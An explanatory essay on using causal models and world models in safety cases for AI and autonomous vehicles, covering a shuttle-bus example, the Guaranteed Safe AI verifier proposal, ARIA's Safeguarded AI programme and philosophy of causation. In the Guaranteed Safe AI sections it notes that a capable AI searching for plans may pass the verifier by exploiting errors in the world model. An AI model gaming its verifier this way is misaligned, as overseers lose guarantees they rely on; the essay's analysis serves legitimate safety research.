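# How far causal models can support safety claims for AI in open environments

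## What are a causal model, a world model and a safety case?

A causal model describes which variables influence which others, and people use it to predict what would happen if someone intervened to change one of them. Epidemiologists and economists have worked with such models for decades. More recently, engineers and AI researchers have proposed basing safety claims on them. They would describe a system's surroundings in a causal model, then use it to show, or even prove, that the system's actions will not cause unacceptable harm. An ambitious version of this idea is called guaranteed safe AI. Several philosophers of science doubt that causal models hold unless people have shut out stray influences, which is often impossible in the places where AI systems work.

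### A causal model with four variables

Suppose that an automated shuttle bus runs on a public road, and that its engineers care about four variables: the visibility V, the speed S, the braking distance B, and whether the trip ends in a collision, C. A structural causal model has one equation per variable, each giving the variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term:

- V = U_V
- S = f_S(V, U_S)
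- B = S²/(2a) + U_B
- C = f_C(V, B, U_C)

The second equation describes a shuttle that slows down when it can see less. In the third, a is the deceleration that the brakes deliver, and doubling the speed roughly quadruples the braking distance. The fourth makes a collision depend on whether the shuttle can stop within the distance it can see. Each equation has causes on the right and their effect on the left. This order matters because solving the third equation for S would be valid algebra but would reverse cause and effect. For example, worn tyres lengthen the braking distance without making the shuttle go faster.

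Each U is a noise term that stands for every unlisted factor affecting its variable, such as tyre wear and road grip in U_B or a pedestrian stepping out in U_C. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this formalism, insists in *The Causal Foundations of Structural Equation Modeling* (2011) that these terms represent real physical factors the modeller has chosen to leave unexplained, not just statistical leftovers. In the simplest case, the noise terms are independent. If an unlisted factor affects two variables, their noise terms are correlated, and the modeller has to include that correlation in the model.

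Pearl also points out that the causal assumptions are expressed by the arrows a modeller leaves out. An arrow allows for a direct influence of any strength between two variables, while leaving it out assumes there is none. Visibility does not appear in the equation for B, so this model implies that fog affects braking distance only by changing the speed, which would be false if the fog also wet the road.

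Some factors do not appear in a causal model even as noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the running example of a gas grill whose flame depends on the gas level and the igniter. The equations leave out oxygen because the modeller assumes there is enough of it, and they are appropriate only while there is. The shuttle model also has background variables, such as the brakes' hydraulic pressure and the state of the road, and its four equations would not change if the brakes lost pressure or the road subsided.

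### Observing a low speed and setting one

The model is called causal because of how it represents interventions. Intervening on speed means setting it from outside, written do(S = s). The modeller replaces the equation for S with S = s and leaves the other three equations unchanged. The resulting predictions can differ sharply from the patterns in the shuttle's logs.

Some invented figures, far too high for a real bus, show how. Let there be fog on 20% of trips, and let the shuttle drive slowly on 90% of foggy trips and 10% of clear ones. Collisions per 10,000 trips are as follows:

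| | Low speed | High speed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 | 2 |
| Fog | 10 | 40 |

Driving slowly is safer in either weather. Yet when the logs are sorted by speed alone, they show about 7.2 collisions per 10,000 slow trips and only 3.0 per 10,000 fast ones, because most slow trips take place in fog. Out of every 10,000 trips, 2,600 are slow, and 1,800 of those are in fog. The rate for slow trips is P(C | S = low), the probability of a collision given that someone has *observed* a low speed.

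Now let the operator cap the speed on every trip. Speed no longer carries any information about the weather, and fog is back to its ordinary 20% share:

P(C | do(S = s)) = Σ_v P(C | S = s, V = v) · P(V = v)

For low speed this gives 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 collisions per 10,000 trips, and for high speed 9.6, so the ranking has reversed. The formula works because visibility is the only common cause of speed and collisions in the model, and the logs record it. Without a record of visibility, the analyst would have only the 7.2 figure, and another million trips would only make that figure more precise. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) argues that in machine learning generally, more of the same data does not help when a hidden factor drives a correlation, and that the learner needs expert knowledge or a different kind of data, such as data from experiments.

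The calculation left the other three equations unchanged. This assumes that each equation describes an "autonomous" mechanism, a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* takes from econometrics. It means, roughly, that one can disrupt the mechanism without disrupting the others. Whether this is true depends on the bus. If a controller keeps the speed down on a long descent by dragging the brakes, it heats them, and hot brakes stop a vehicle less well. Setting S then also changes the equation for B, and the true figure is worse than 2.8. The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock exclude such cases by definition, since they require an intervention to affect the outcome only through the variable it sets. An engineer still has to find out whether the controller's way of slowing the bus counts as an intervention in their sense.

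### World models

A world model is a representation of an environment that predicts how it will change, including in response to a system's actions. People can write one by hand (the four equations above are a very small example), or a machine can learn one from data. Many researchers use the term more loosely. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotic manipulation, reports that researchers still dispute the term's meaning and agree only that it involves an internal representation of how the environment behaves and what actions lead to. Kori and Russo (2026) write in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* that researchers apply the term to systems that predict what comes next, to systems that compress observations into useful variables, and to causal models.

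Most learned world models make predictions. A typical driving model takes recorded video and the car's actions and learns to generate the next few seconds. According to Kori and Russo, its output can be read as the effect of an action, as calculated with do(·), if some technical requirements are met and no unmeasured factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome. Randomising the actions would rule out such a factor. If these conditions are not met, the output is a prediction of what tends to follow when drivers act that way, like the 7.2 in the shuttle's logs.

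Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, give a lower bound on the resulting error when an agent sets the action itself, even for the best possible predictor trained on observation alone. In their linear case, the expected squared error is at least the squared product of the hidden factor's strength and the amount by which intervening shifts that factor's average. The bound is zero only if one of the two is zero. Ordinary testing may not expose the fault. Developers usually check a learned model on recordings they held back from training, but *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) proves that models can agree on everything the recording process ever reaches and still disagree about interventions.

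Accurate predictions do not establish that a model has learned the mechanism behind what it predicts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted trajectories accurately, even for solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force acting on a planet, which should have been easy for a model that had learned Newtonian mechanics. Its force predictions were poor, and the gravitational law that best described them was nonsensical and changed with the sample of solar systems. This network was trained on little besides orbits, so the result does not prove that no learned model can recover a mechanism.

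Driving models have shown a similar gap in a setting that should have favoured them. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated benchmark that provides the true outcome of an action the car did not take. The benchmark covers a short horizon, and the other road users behave exactly as they did before. The direct predictions of two representative models still failed to match the true outcome.

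Some errors in driving models come from gaps in the training data rather than from hidden common causes. Road recordings contain few crashes, so a model learns what follows a dangerous moment mainly from cases that ended safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) traces over-optimistic predictions to this source, and *ReSim* (2025) likewise describes models trained only on expert driving as predicting outcomes that are consistently safe and inaccurate. More data can help if it covers the missing cases. The first project added videos of real accidents, and the second added bad driving from a simulator.

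### Safety cases and the places they cover

A safety case is a structured, auditable argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting, backed by evidence and stated assumptions. It is a type of assurance case, as defined in the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026. For the shuttle, the top-level claim might be that it will injure fewer than some stated number of people per million kilometres on a particular route. The argument would go through the ways the shuttle could hurt someone and explain what prevents each. Brake tests, sensor trials and driving logs would be evidence. One assumption would be that the operator replaces the brake pads on schedule.

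*What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains how supporting a safety case differs from prediction. A predictive model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but the people responsible for the safety case need to know how safety changes when visibility deteriorates or the sensors degrade, and which of their assumptions then stop holding. Those are questions about interventions and changed conditions, so Jie Zou, a researcher at the University of York, wants world models with an explicit causal structure. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal version, built on structural causal models, that specifies the conditions in which a system can operate safely.

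Engineers of road vehicles call such circumstances the operational design domain, meaning the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) reports that the industry standard SAE J3016 includes environmental, geographical and time limits in this domain, as well as the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. The shuttle's domain might be one route, in daylight, below 30 km/h, with at least 50 metres of visibility.

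In a closed setting, everything that can affect the outcome has been listed. Chess is closed because its rules fix every piece and every move, even though it has more positions than anyone could inspect. In an open environment, influences, objects or situations can appear that the model does not list. Lange and Kording similarly write that a closed system may be very complex but only an open-ended one allows true novelty. Writing down a domain does not close the setting. The shuttle's route is open even on a clear morning at 25 km/h, since a mattress may fall off a lorry or a resident may put up a large mirror at a bend. Noise terms do not close it either, because they cover unlisted factors only as long as those factors keep varying as they did when the engineers estimated the noise.

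### From the model to the road

Suppose the engineers now prove, from their four equations and the logged figures, that capping the speed keeps collisions at or below 2.8 per 10,000 trips. To apply this proof about the equations to a real bus, as the safety case requires, they need the further premise that the model matches the world closely enough, in the respects that matter, to support their conclusion. This is the claim of model adequacy, and it is always relative to a use. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) defines an adequate model as one adequate for the purposes to which an agent will put it. The same four equations could work well for planning a timetable but be useless for estimating injuries.

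Pearl writes that every result from a causal model has the form "if A then C", where A is the set of assumptions, and anyone who accepts A must accept C. Suppose the fog freezes on the road one winter, which never happened while the engineers were collecting logs. Visibility and braking distance are now connected in a way the model rules out, and slow trips in fog end in a collision 30 times in 10,000 instead of 10. With the speed cap in force, the overall rate is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 1 = 6.8 per 10,000, more than twice the proven limit. Rechecking the proof would not reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in A. Pearl warns that data can test only a small portion of the assumptions in A, and that the rest depend on scientific judgement.

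## Why would anyone rest a safety case on a causal model?

The proof failed in the frozen fog even though every step was correct. The case for using a causal model anyway starts from two limits of relying on test drives instead. Serious collisions are so rare that engineers would have to drive the bus an enormous distance to rule them out, and the results would cover only conditions like those on the test drives.

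### The distance a test needs

If the target for an automated vehicle is, for example, an average of 3.85 million km between collisions, its developers have to drive about 11.6 million km without a collision to show with 95% confidence that the vehicle meets it. That is roughly three times the target distance.

Suppose that collisions occur independently of each other and at a constant rate, one every M km on average. The probability of driving D km without a collision is then

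P(no collision in D km) = e^(−D/M)

A vehicle that just misses the target might still pass the test by luck. To keep the probability of that at or below 5%, the developers need

e^(−D/M) ≤ 0.05, which means D ≥ M · ln 20 ≈ 3M

Three times 3.85 million km is 11.55 million km. Ten shuttles that each covered 150 km a day would need 21 years.

They may well need a longer test. If one collision happens during the test, the factor rises from 3 to about 4.7 and the distance to 18.3 million km. Even a vehicle that truly averages twice the target distance between collisions has only a 22% chance of finishing the original test without one. The test distance also grows in proportion to the target, so testing for an injury a hundred times rarer than these collisions would take more than a billion kilometres. Whenever the engineers change the software, they also have to argue that the old kilometres still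 count.

Åsljung (2017), in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, judged that measuring the accident rate in real traffic would not be feasible. Large fleets have since driven the distances needed to do so. Waymo reports that its driverless taxis had driven more than 270 million miles (about 435 million km) in five US metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. This is strong evidence about those taxis in those cities, but Waymo gathered it on public roads, so it could not have justified putting the first driverless taxi there. Analysts also caution, according to Quartz (2026), that the taxis drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

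Near misses are much more common than collisions, so estimating the collision rate from them can save a great deal of driving. Åsljung did this using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes. He tried it on rear-end collisions, with data from human drivers, and it worked better when he measured how close a car came to the point where a crash was unavoidable, rather than to the crash itself. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) applies the same theory to field data from Volvo. The method depends on collisions having the same causes as the near misses. If a mattress falls off a lorry in the fifth year of service, for example, near misses from the first year would not reflect that hazard.

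### Conditions missing from the test

Using a constant rate in the calculation also assumes that the mix of conditions stays the same. Suppose there is black ice on one kilometre in every 100,000. A test of 11.6 million km then includes 116 km of ice. By the same factor of three, completing the test without a collision rules out only crash rates on ice higher than one every 39 km. A vehicle that crashed every 39 km on ice, and never anywhere else, would meet the target of 3.85 million km. If a hard winter then put ice on one kilometre in a hundred, that vehicle would crash every 3,900 km. If the test included no ice, its result would set no limit on the crash rate on ice.

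Test engineers stage difficult conditions on purpose. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every driving situation, and asks instead for test cases that cover all the essential scenarios in the design. To decide which scenarios are essential, engineers need some idea of what affects what. They would test on ice and in fog, but not separately for each day of the week, because they believe that ice affects braking and the day of the week does not. So a test plan depends on a causal model, even if nobody has written it down.

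### Combining evidence from separate tests

Writing the model down lets engineers draw conclusions about conditions they have never driven in. Suppose they test the shuttle on an icy track and find that its brakes slow it by only 1 m/s², compared with 5 m/s² on dry tarmac. They put both figures into the braking equation, B = S²/(2a), ignoring reaction time and noise. From 30 km/h, the shuttle needs about 7 m to stop on a dry road and 35 m on ice. The engineers can conclude, without driving the route in freezing fog, that 30 km/h is too fast when visibility is down to 20 m. They can also calculate that at 22 km/h the shuttle would stop within that distance, in just under 19 m.

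Logs from the route could not have provided this answer if they contained no icy trips. The engineers got it by measuring one mechanism where it was safe and assuming that it works the same way on the route. This is the autonomy assumption from the shuttle model, and it lets the engineers use a few hundred braking tests instead of millions of kilometres of driving. There is also a theoretical argument for causal models, because some theorems suggest that an agent that copes with enough changes to its environment must have learned one.

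Engineers can also use the causal model to work out what to check when something changes. If the operator buys new tyres, the engineers know that the braking equation needs new measurements, while the record of how often fog occurs is still valid. They can't work this out from a statistical summary of past collisions, because it combines the effects of the old tyres, the weather and everything else into a single rate.

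### Operating conditions as linked variables

Zou and colleagues at York have built a method, Structural Causal World Models, around this advantage. An operational design domain is normally a list of separate limits, but their models represent its conditions as variables with causal links between them. The variables describe the surroundings, the context and the system's own state, and the model combines logical constraints on them with probabilities.

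The shuttle example shows what a causal model adds to a list of operating limits. Suppose the operator wants to lower the minimum visibility from 50 m to 30 m and keep the speed limit at 30 km/h. Each limit looks reasonable by itself, since the shuttle can stop in 7 m on a dry road. In a causal model, however, an engineer would draw arrows from air temperature to both road condition and fog. Working backwards from a collision, the engineer would find the hazard of freezing fog, in which the shuttle needs 35 m to stop but visibility may be only 30 m. The engineer could then derive a safety requirement, such as keeping the speed below 27 km/h whenever the road may be icy. To meet that requirement, the shuttle must detect ice while it is running, so the model also helps engineers identify what to monitor.

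Zou also sees causal models as a way to keep the parts of a large project consistent. The people who build the perception software, the simulator, the run-time monitors and the safety case may define poor visibility or acceptable risk differently. A shared model would at least expose the disagreement. For example, if the simulator team treats fog and ice as independent and the safety team does not, someone comparing the two models can see that an arrow is missing.

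There is still little evidence for the method. Zou and colleagues illustrate the hazard analysis and the derivation of requirements with examples from autonomous driving, but they report no empirical test in their summary of the work. The examples suggest that engineers can apply the method, but not whether they would find more hazards with it than with ordinary checklists. An experiment could feasibly test this by giving two teams the same vehicle and route, one using the method and the other a checklist, and comparing their hazard lists with what later goes wrong.

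### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a more ambitious use of models in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They had in mind AI systems far more capable than a shuttle's controller, and for such systems testing has an additional weakness. Black ice does not look for gaps in a test plan, but a capable AI system pursuing a goal may find a harmful course of action that no tester thought of. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore recommends that an AI's outputs should not reach the world directly. They should first pass through a check that has three components:

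- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, which others can audit, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

For the shuttle, the AI would propose a plan, such as a speed for each stretch of the route. The verifier would then try to prove from the world model that following the plan would keep the probability of a collision below a stated bound. If it succeeded, the shuttle would follow the plan; otherwise, it would do something more cautious, such as stopping. The AI itself can be completely opaque, because the proof concerns the plan and its consequences.

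The world model in this scheme is causal in that it has to predict how the world would change if the AI produced a particular output, according to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal. In the earlier notation, the verifier needs P(harm | do(plan)), the probability of harm if the system carries out the plan. Past rates of harm under similar plans could be misleading, as the shuttle's raw logs were. The model could consist of structural equations with one noise term each, but differential equations or a simulator could also work if they correctly predict the effects of actions.

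The guarantee can take several forms. The strongest is a yes or no answer, such as a proof that two subsystems never run at the same time. More often it would be a bound on a probability, such as a proof that the chance of a component overheating is at most 1%. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also allows for a weaker kind, in which the computed bound is certain to become correct if the computer runs for long enough, though nobody can be sure that it has done so yet. A safety case that reports "a proof" without specifying which kind doesn't tell readers how strong the guarantee is.

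Guarantees may also cover only a short time. The defence allows for this with a design that has two controllers, an advanced one and a simple, cautious one. The verifier has to show only that the system will stay, over the next couple of steps, in a condition from which the cautious controller can recover, not that the advanced controller will be safe all day. A shuttle, for example, might drive as its AI proposes as long as it could always still brake to a halt.

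### How much the world model can leave open

The proposal asks for what its defenders call a sound overapproximation, a model whose claims can be imprecise but must be true. Requiring a model to predict everything exactly would be hopeless. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that implies only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. That claim leaves the actual value open, but it can still be true and may be all that safety requires.

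The idea extends to probabilities. An ordinary probabilistic model has one distribution over what might happen. For many questions about the road, engineers have no good basis for choosing one, a situation known as Knightian uncertainty. They can instead keep a whole set of distributions, 𝒫, and ask the verifier to prove that the plan is acceptable under every one of them:

max over P in 𝒫 of P(harm | do(plan)) ≤ ε

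Here ε is the highest acceptable probability of harm. If the set contains the true distribution, the bound holds in the world as well as in the model, even if nobody knows which distribution is the true one.

For example, the engineers may not know how slippery the road will be. They assume that the brakes will slow the shuttle by between 1 and 5 m/s², but not how likely each value is. At any value in that range, the shuttle stops from 30 km/h within 35 m. On most days, though, the shuttle could safely go much faster than the proof allows. If the engineers widen the range until it includes a complete loss of braking, they can no longer prove anything useful.

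This only partly answers the complaint that the world is too uncertain to model, because the engineers widened the range of a variable they had already listed. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from uncertainty that comes from missing variables, omitted relations or an incorrect structure. Better-calibrated probabilities cannot recover a hazard that the model doesn't represent. For example, no range of braking values accounts for a mirror at a bend that makes the shuttle's cameras show an empty road.

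### Has the problem only moved?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI have focused on this step from the model to the world. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that any proofs will at best concern severely simplified and uncertain representations of the world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had verified its onboard software, but they had proved only that the program would run as designed, not that the landing would succeed or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the program.

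Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes a similar point in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He has long experience with software testing, including maintaining Hypothesis, a widely used tool that searches for inputs on which a program breaks its stated rules, and he says he likes formal verification. He objects that the three-part scheme doesn't solve the problem and that its advocates have "just moved it around a bit", because developers must now convince everyone that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why they think it won't.

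The defenders agree that the guarantee is about a model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least writes them down for others to inspect. This is a fair reply to Hatfield-Dodds, because moving a problem can be worthwhile if that makes it easier to work on, and explicit assumptions are easier to criticise than the judgement of an experienced test team. But writing assumptions down does not make them true, and a formal proof may lead readers to examine them less carefully than they should.

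Skalse argues that the modelling task is smaller than critics suppose. The world model has to predict only the variables that matter to the safety specification, and only for the outputs the AI may produce. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given magnitude without modelling the earth's climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without modelling the people who use it. Skalse concludes that proving that an AI never tampers with a particular sensor might not require a very detailed model either.

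Skalse's most detailed example is a chess program that must not lose within a certain number of moves. Human testers could play against it many times, but they might still miss a strategy that beats it. Developers could instead train a second network to predict the legal moves, which is much easier than learning to play well. They could estimate statistically how often this network is wrong, then prove that the chess program cannot lose within that number of moves if the network's version of the rules is right. Skalse calls this a toy example and admits that the result is not absolute proof, partly because the chess program might exploit errors in the network's version of the rules.

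That admission matters beyond chess. Capable AI systems may find whatever the testers missed, which is a reason to want proofs. But a system that searches for plans that pass the verifier will also tend to find plans that pass because the world model is wrong. A low average error rate in the model is little reassurance if the search leads to the cases the model gets wrong. Chess is also an unusually easy case for the argument, because its rules do not change and nothing outside the board affects the game.

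DNA synthesis shows how the choice of specification affects what a safety proof has to model. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had proposed that machines that make DNA should carry safety proofs. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that a sequence is harmless to humans, and said that it would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, said that they had meant a much more modest proof. A safety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make any others. This requires a model of the machine and of the ways someone might tamper with it, but no model of the human body. The board would still need biology to decide which sequences are safe, so the guarantee depends on the board's list being right.

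The defence goes further than Omohundro. It proposes to screen viruses by modelling how each of their proteins interacts with the proteins on the surface of human cells, and to treat a virus as harmless if none of its proteins can help it enter a cell. This would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, as one expects of a cautious approximation. It would catch every dangerous sequence only if there were no other way for a sequence to do harm. The proof could not establish this, because it would be one of the proof's assumptions.

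### Which settings suit the approach

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that the method suits problems that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as managing electrical grids and supply chains. It acknowledges that the method does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally, and that it works less well for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless individual differences average out.

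A public road is an awkward case by this standard. The defence lists autonomous vehicles among the current or near-future applications, and well-understood physics governs much of what a vehicle does. But knowing how pedestrians behave on average does not help the shuttle stop for the particular person who steps out in front of it. Engineers could make the worst-case assumption that anyone near the kerb may step out at any moment, but the shuttle would then crawl past every bus stop. They might accept such a slow shuttle on a quiet campus but find it useless in a city centre.

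A sceptic who had been offered co-authorship of the original paper made this point in a comment on the defence. The sceptic wrote that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the programme is feasible, but about the need for rigorous guarantees on current or near-future AI when arguing that it is important. The sceptic did not believe that anyone would produce sound approximations tight enough to be useful, and called the programme "vaporware". Another commenter thought this was unfair to a proposal less than a year old, with several funded projects under way to test it.

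The same sceptic said that the proposal's run-time monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and a monitor would look for signs that the model has stopped matching the world. The complaint about scope is harder to answer. The reply in the defence is that many narrow applications could add up, and that securing power grids and water supplies would itself limit the damage a rogue AI could do. That is a good reason to fund the work, but it gives no assurance about AI systems whose tasks take them outside those domains.

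### What changed at ARIA

The best-known attempt to build such a system is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. Originally, it aimed to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues had described. One part would develop the modelling and proof tools, another would train specialised AI systems to use them, and a third would apply the results.

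In November 2025 ARIA dropped the specialised AI systems. Dalrymple said in an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that frontier models had improved faster than he expected when he designed the programme, and that he now thought many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway. Applications for the next phase were about to close, and he thought it more likely than not that no team would be selected, so ARIA stopped the selection. It instead extended the tools beyond the control of physical systems to software, hardware and other areas. The agency said its conviction in the vision was unchanged.

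A new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, followed in May 2026. In it Ammann, who by then directed the programme, gives two reasons for the change. The first is the pace of AI progress, which led ARIA to move £18 million from fine-tuning machine learning models to the tools. The second is that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Neither reason is that world models had failed, and the thesis keeps formal world models and still calls for tools that can represent Knightian uncertainty. One of its example safety specifications is explicitly causal because it sets an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

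Parts of the new thesis nevertheless support the critics' view of where the difficulty lies. Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs, but expected the hardest work to remain in modelling and specification. Ammann writes that as machines do more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which people will need to audit carefully. She suggests that for subjects such as epidemiology and the climate, where the causal structure is uncertain, the goal may have to shift from showing that a model is correct to showing that it is consistent.

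The applications now begin with cybersecurity, partly because, according to ARIA's interview, results come back faster in information technology than elsewhere. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. In HACMS, an earlier American programme that Ammann recounts, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard. Software is a favourable place to start because engineers write both the program and the rules by which it runs. A verified firewall would be valuable and would show how little effort proofs now take, but it would give the shuttle's engineers very little evidence about whether their model of the road is missing a variable.

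## Do causal claims hold only for systems isolated from their surroundings?

Any model of the shuttle's road leaves out things that could affect the outcome. More than a century ago, the philosopher Bertrand Russell used physics to argue that the same is true of every causal claim, even "braking stops the bus". He concluded that philosophers should stop using the word "cause". Few have done so, but the replies to his argument help explain when people can safely ignore what a causal model leaves out.

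### Russell's argument from physics

Russell (1912), in *On the Notion of Cause*, imagines putting a penny into a ticket machine. The penny seems to cause the ticket to come out, but an earthquake could upset the machine first. To guarantee the ticket, the cause must also include the absence of an earthquake and of any other interference from the surroundings. Each added condition makes the full cause less likely to happen again. Once it covers the whole surroundings, it will probably happen only once, and the rule "same cause, same effect" can no longer be used to predict anything.

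Russell thought that advanced sciences manage without such rules. Astronomers have equations that relate the positions and velocities of all the bodies in a system at one moment to their positions at any earlier or later moment. In Russell's words, "there is merely a formula", and it does not label one body's position as a cause and another's as an effect.

Hartry Field revived the argument in *Causation in a Physical World* (2003). Relativity rules out interference from very distant events, since no influence travels faster than light, but the region that remains is huge. Eagle's *Causal Fictionalism* (2023) restates the difficulty by pointing out that the laws fix what happens at a point only if one specifies everything on a complete slice through the region from which light could have reached it, because something in any unspecified part could interfere.

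The shuttle takes about 1.7 seconds to stop from 30 km/h on a dry road. Light travels about 500,000 km in that time, farther than the distance to the Moon, so the engineers would need the exact state of everything within that range to derive from fundamental laws that the shuttle will stop. Their braking equation works with only a speed, a deceleration and a noise term.

### Causes in limited domains

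John Norton, a philosopher of physics, agrees with Russell that cause and effect are not part of the world's basic laws, but he does not want to abolish the concepts. *Causation as Folk Science* compares causes to caloric, the fluid that eighteenth-century chemists took heat to be. Caloric does not exist, but heat spreading along a metal bar behaves just like a fluid, because energy is conserved and no heat is turning into motion or motion into heat. Modern physics implies that the old theory gives the right answers within that domain. Norton thinks causal talk is right in the same way, in domains he calls hospitable.

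An engineer could use the caloric theory to calculate how the shuttle's hot brake disc cools overnight, but the theory fails as soon as the driver brakes, because braking turns motion into heat. Physicists know exactly where the theory's domain ends because they have a deeper theory of heat, whereas the shuttle's engineers have no deeper theory of the road from which to work out where their four equations stop holding.

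Norton also argues that no universal principle of causality could be true, even in Newton's physics. He describes a frictionless dome with a point mass at rest on top. The dome's shape is such that, in suitable units, the outward force at distance r from the top is √r, so the mass obeys

d²r/dt² = √r

In one solution, the mass stays at the top for ever (r = 0). But for any time T, there is another solution in which it stays there until T and then slides off, with r = (t − T)⁴/144. Nothing changes at T to set it moving, and the theory gives no probability for when it will move. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Physics*, some philosophers reply that Newtonian physics includes a limit on how abruptly a force can vary, which this dome violates. James Woodward answers instead that causal reasoning can be useful in some domains without holding in all of them.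 This is enough for a safety case, which needs causal claims about one bus on one route.

It is harder to tell which domains are hospitable. Norton gives the weather as an example of one that isn't, at least for anyone looking for a single main cause, because the smallest disturbances may have the largest effects.

### The rock on the desk

In *Isolation and folk physics* (2005), the philosopher Adam Elga tries to explain why causal claims work in so much of everyday life. He starts with a rock on a desk. People think of the rock as having a few fixed dispositions, such as sliding when pushed and shattering when hit with a sledgehammer. They expect it to sit still unless something nearby disturbs it.

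The speed of light explains little of this. It prevents anything happening on the Sun now from affecting the rock in the next ten seconds. But light can cross the Earth in a twentieth of a second, so relativity does not rule out a blink in the opposite hemisphere affecting what the rock does in the next second.

Elga gives two reasons why it does not. One is that the forces reaching the rock from far away are either tiny or nearly constant. The strong and weak nuclear forces die away beyond the scale of atoms. Electromagnetic forces reach further, but few large objects on Earth carry a strong charge. Gravity reaches furthest, but the masses around us do not move much in a short time, so their pull stays nearly constant.

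The other reason is statistical. A tiny difference in force could still matter if something amplified it, as would happen with a rock balanced on its edge. But a rock lying on a desk could be in any of an enormous number of microscopic states, and such a difference would change what the rock visibly does in very few of them. Physicists can't show that such a change is very improbable from the laws of motion alone, which even permit a boulder to hover in mid-air if enough extra air molecules strike it from below. They also need an assumption about how likely the various initial states are.

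The rock is only approximately isolated. Its molecules respond to movements in the next room, and a supernova on the far side of the Earth would disturb it. Elga shows that distant events are very unlikely to affect the rock's rough, visible behaviour, as long as there are no gigantic explosions and the Earth keeps roughly its present mass. Nobody has to arrange or maintain this isolation, whereas the set-ups that the philosopher Nancy Cartwright calls nomological machines have to be shielded.

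Elga then applies this to causal graphs, in which each node is a system and each arrow shows one system disturbing another from its default behaviour. If the rough behaviour of every object depended on small variations everywhere, no object would have a default behaviour, and no manageable list of dispositions would describe it. Its node would need so many incoming arrows that the graph would be useless. Pearl argued that the assumptions in a structural model lie in the arrows the modeller leaves out. Elga's account gives a physical reason why people can leave out nearly all possible arrows when they model rocks, brakes and road surfaces.

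### Systems that respond to small differences

Some objects respond to faint, distant influences, but Elga argues that many of these still fit into a simple causal model. Some are what he calls detector-like, meaning that they are sensitive to only one or a few kinds of distant influence. A good light detector can register a single photon but doesn't respond to vibrations in the ground, while a seismometer responds to vibrations but not to light. A modeller can add an arrow for light or vibration and treat the device as isolated from everything else.

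Other systems are sensitive to almost everything. Elga's example is the Brownian amplifier, a device with a speck of dust floating in a sealed glass container. Every ten minutes, the device whistles if the speck last moved left and beeps if it last moved right. Moving a one-pound rock on the Moon by a foot would very soon change the whole pattern of whistles and beeps. A full causal graph of the amplifier would need an arrow from practically every chunk of matter for miles around.

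Elga models the amplifier more simply, as a chance device that beeps half the time, whatever is happening elsewhere. He calls such systems quasi-chancy, because they may be deterministic underneath. To test the model, he asks whether a gambler could make money in the long run by betting on the next sound at fair odds. She would need a rule of the form "bet on a beep whenever condition C holds", where she can detect C in advance. C might be that the last sound was a beep, or that the euro has just risen against the dollar. For any C that a person could detect, about half of the sounds that follow will very probably be beeps. If the world is deterministic, some condition does pick out the beeps, but it involves the details of nearly all the matter for miles around, which nobody could observe.

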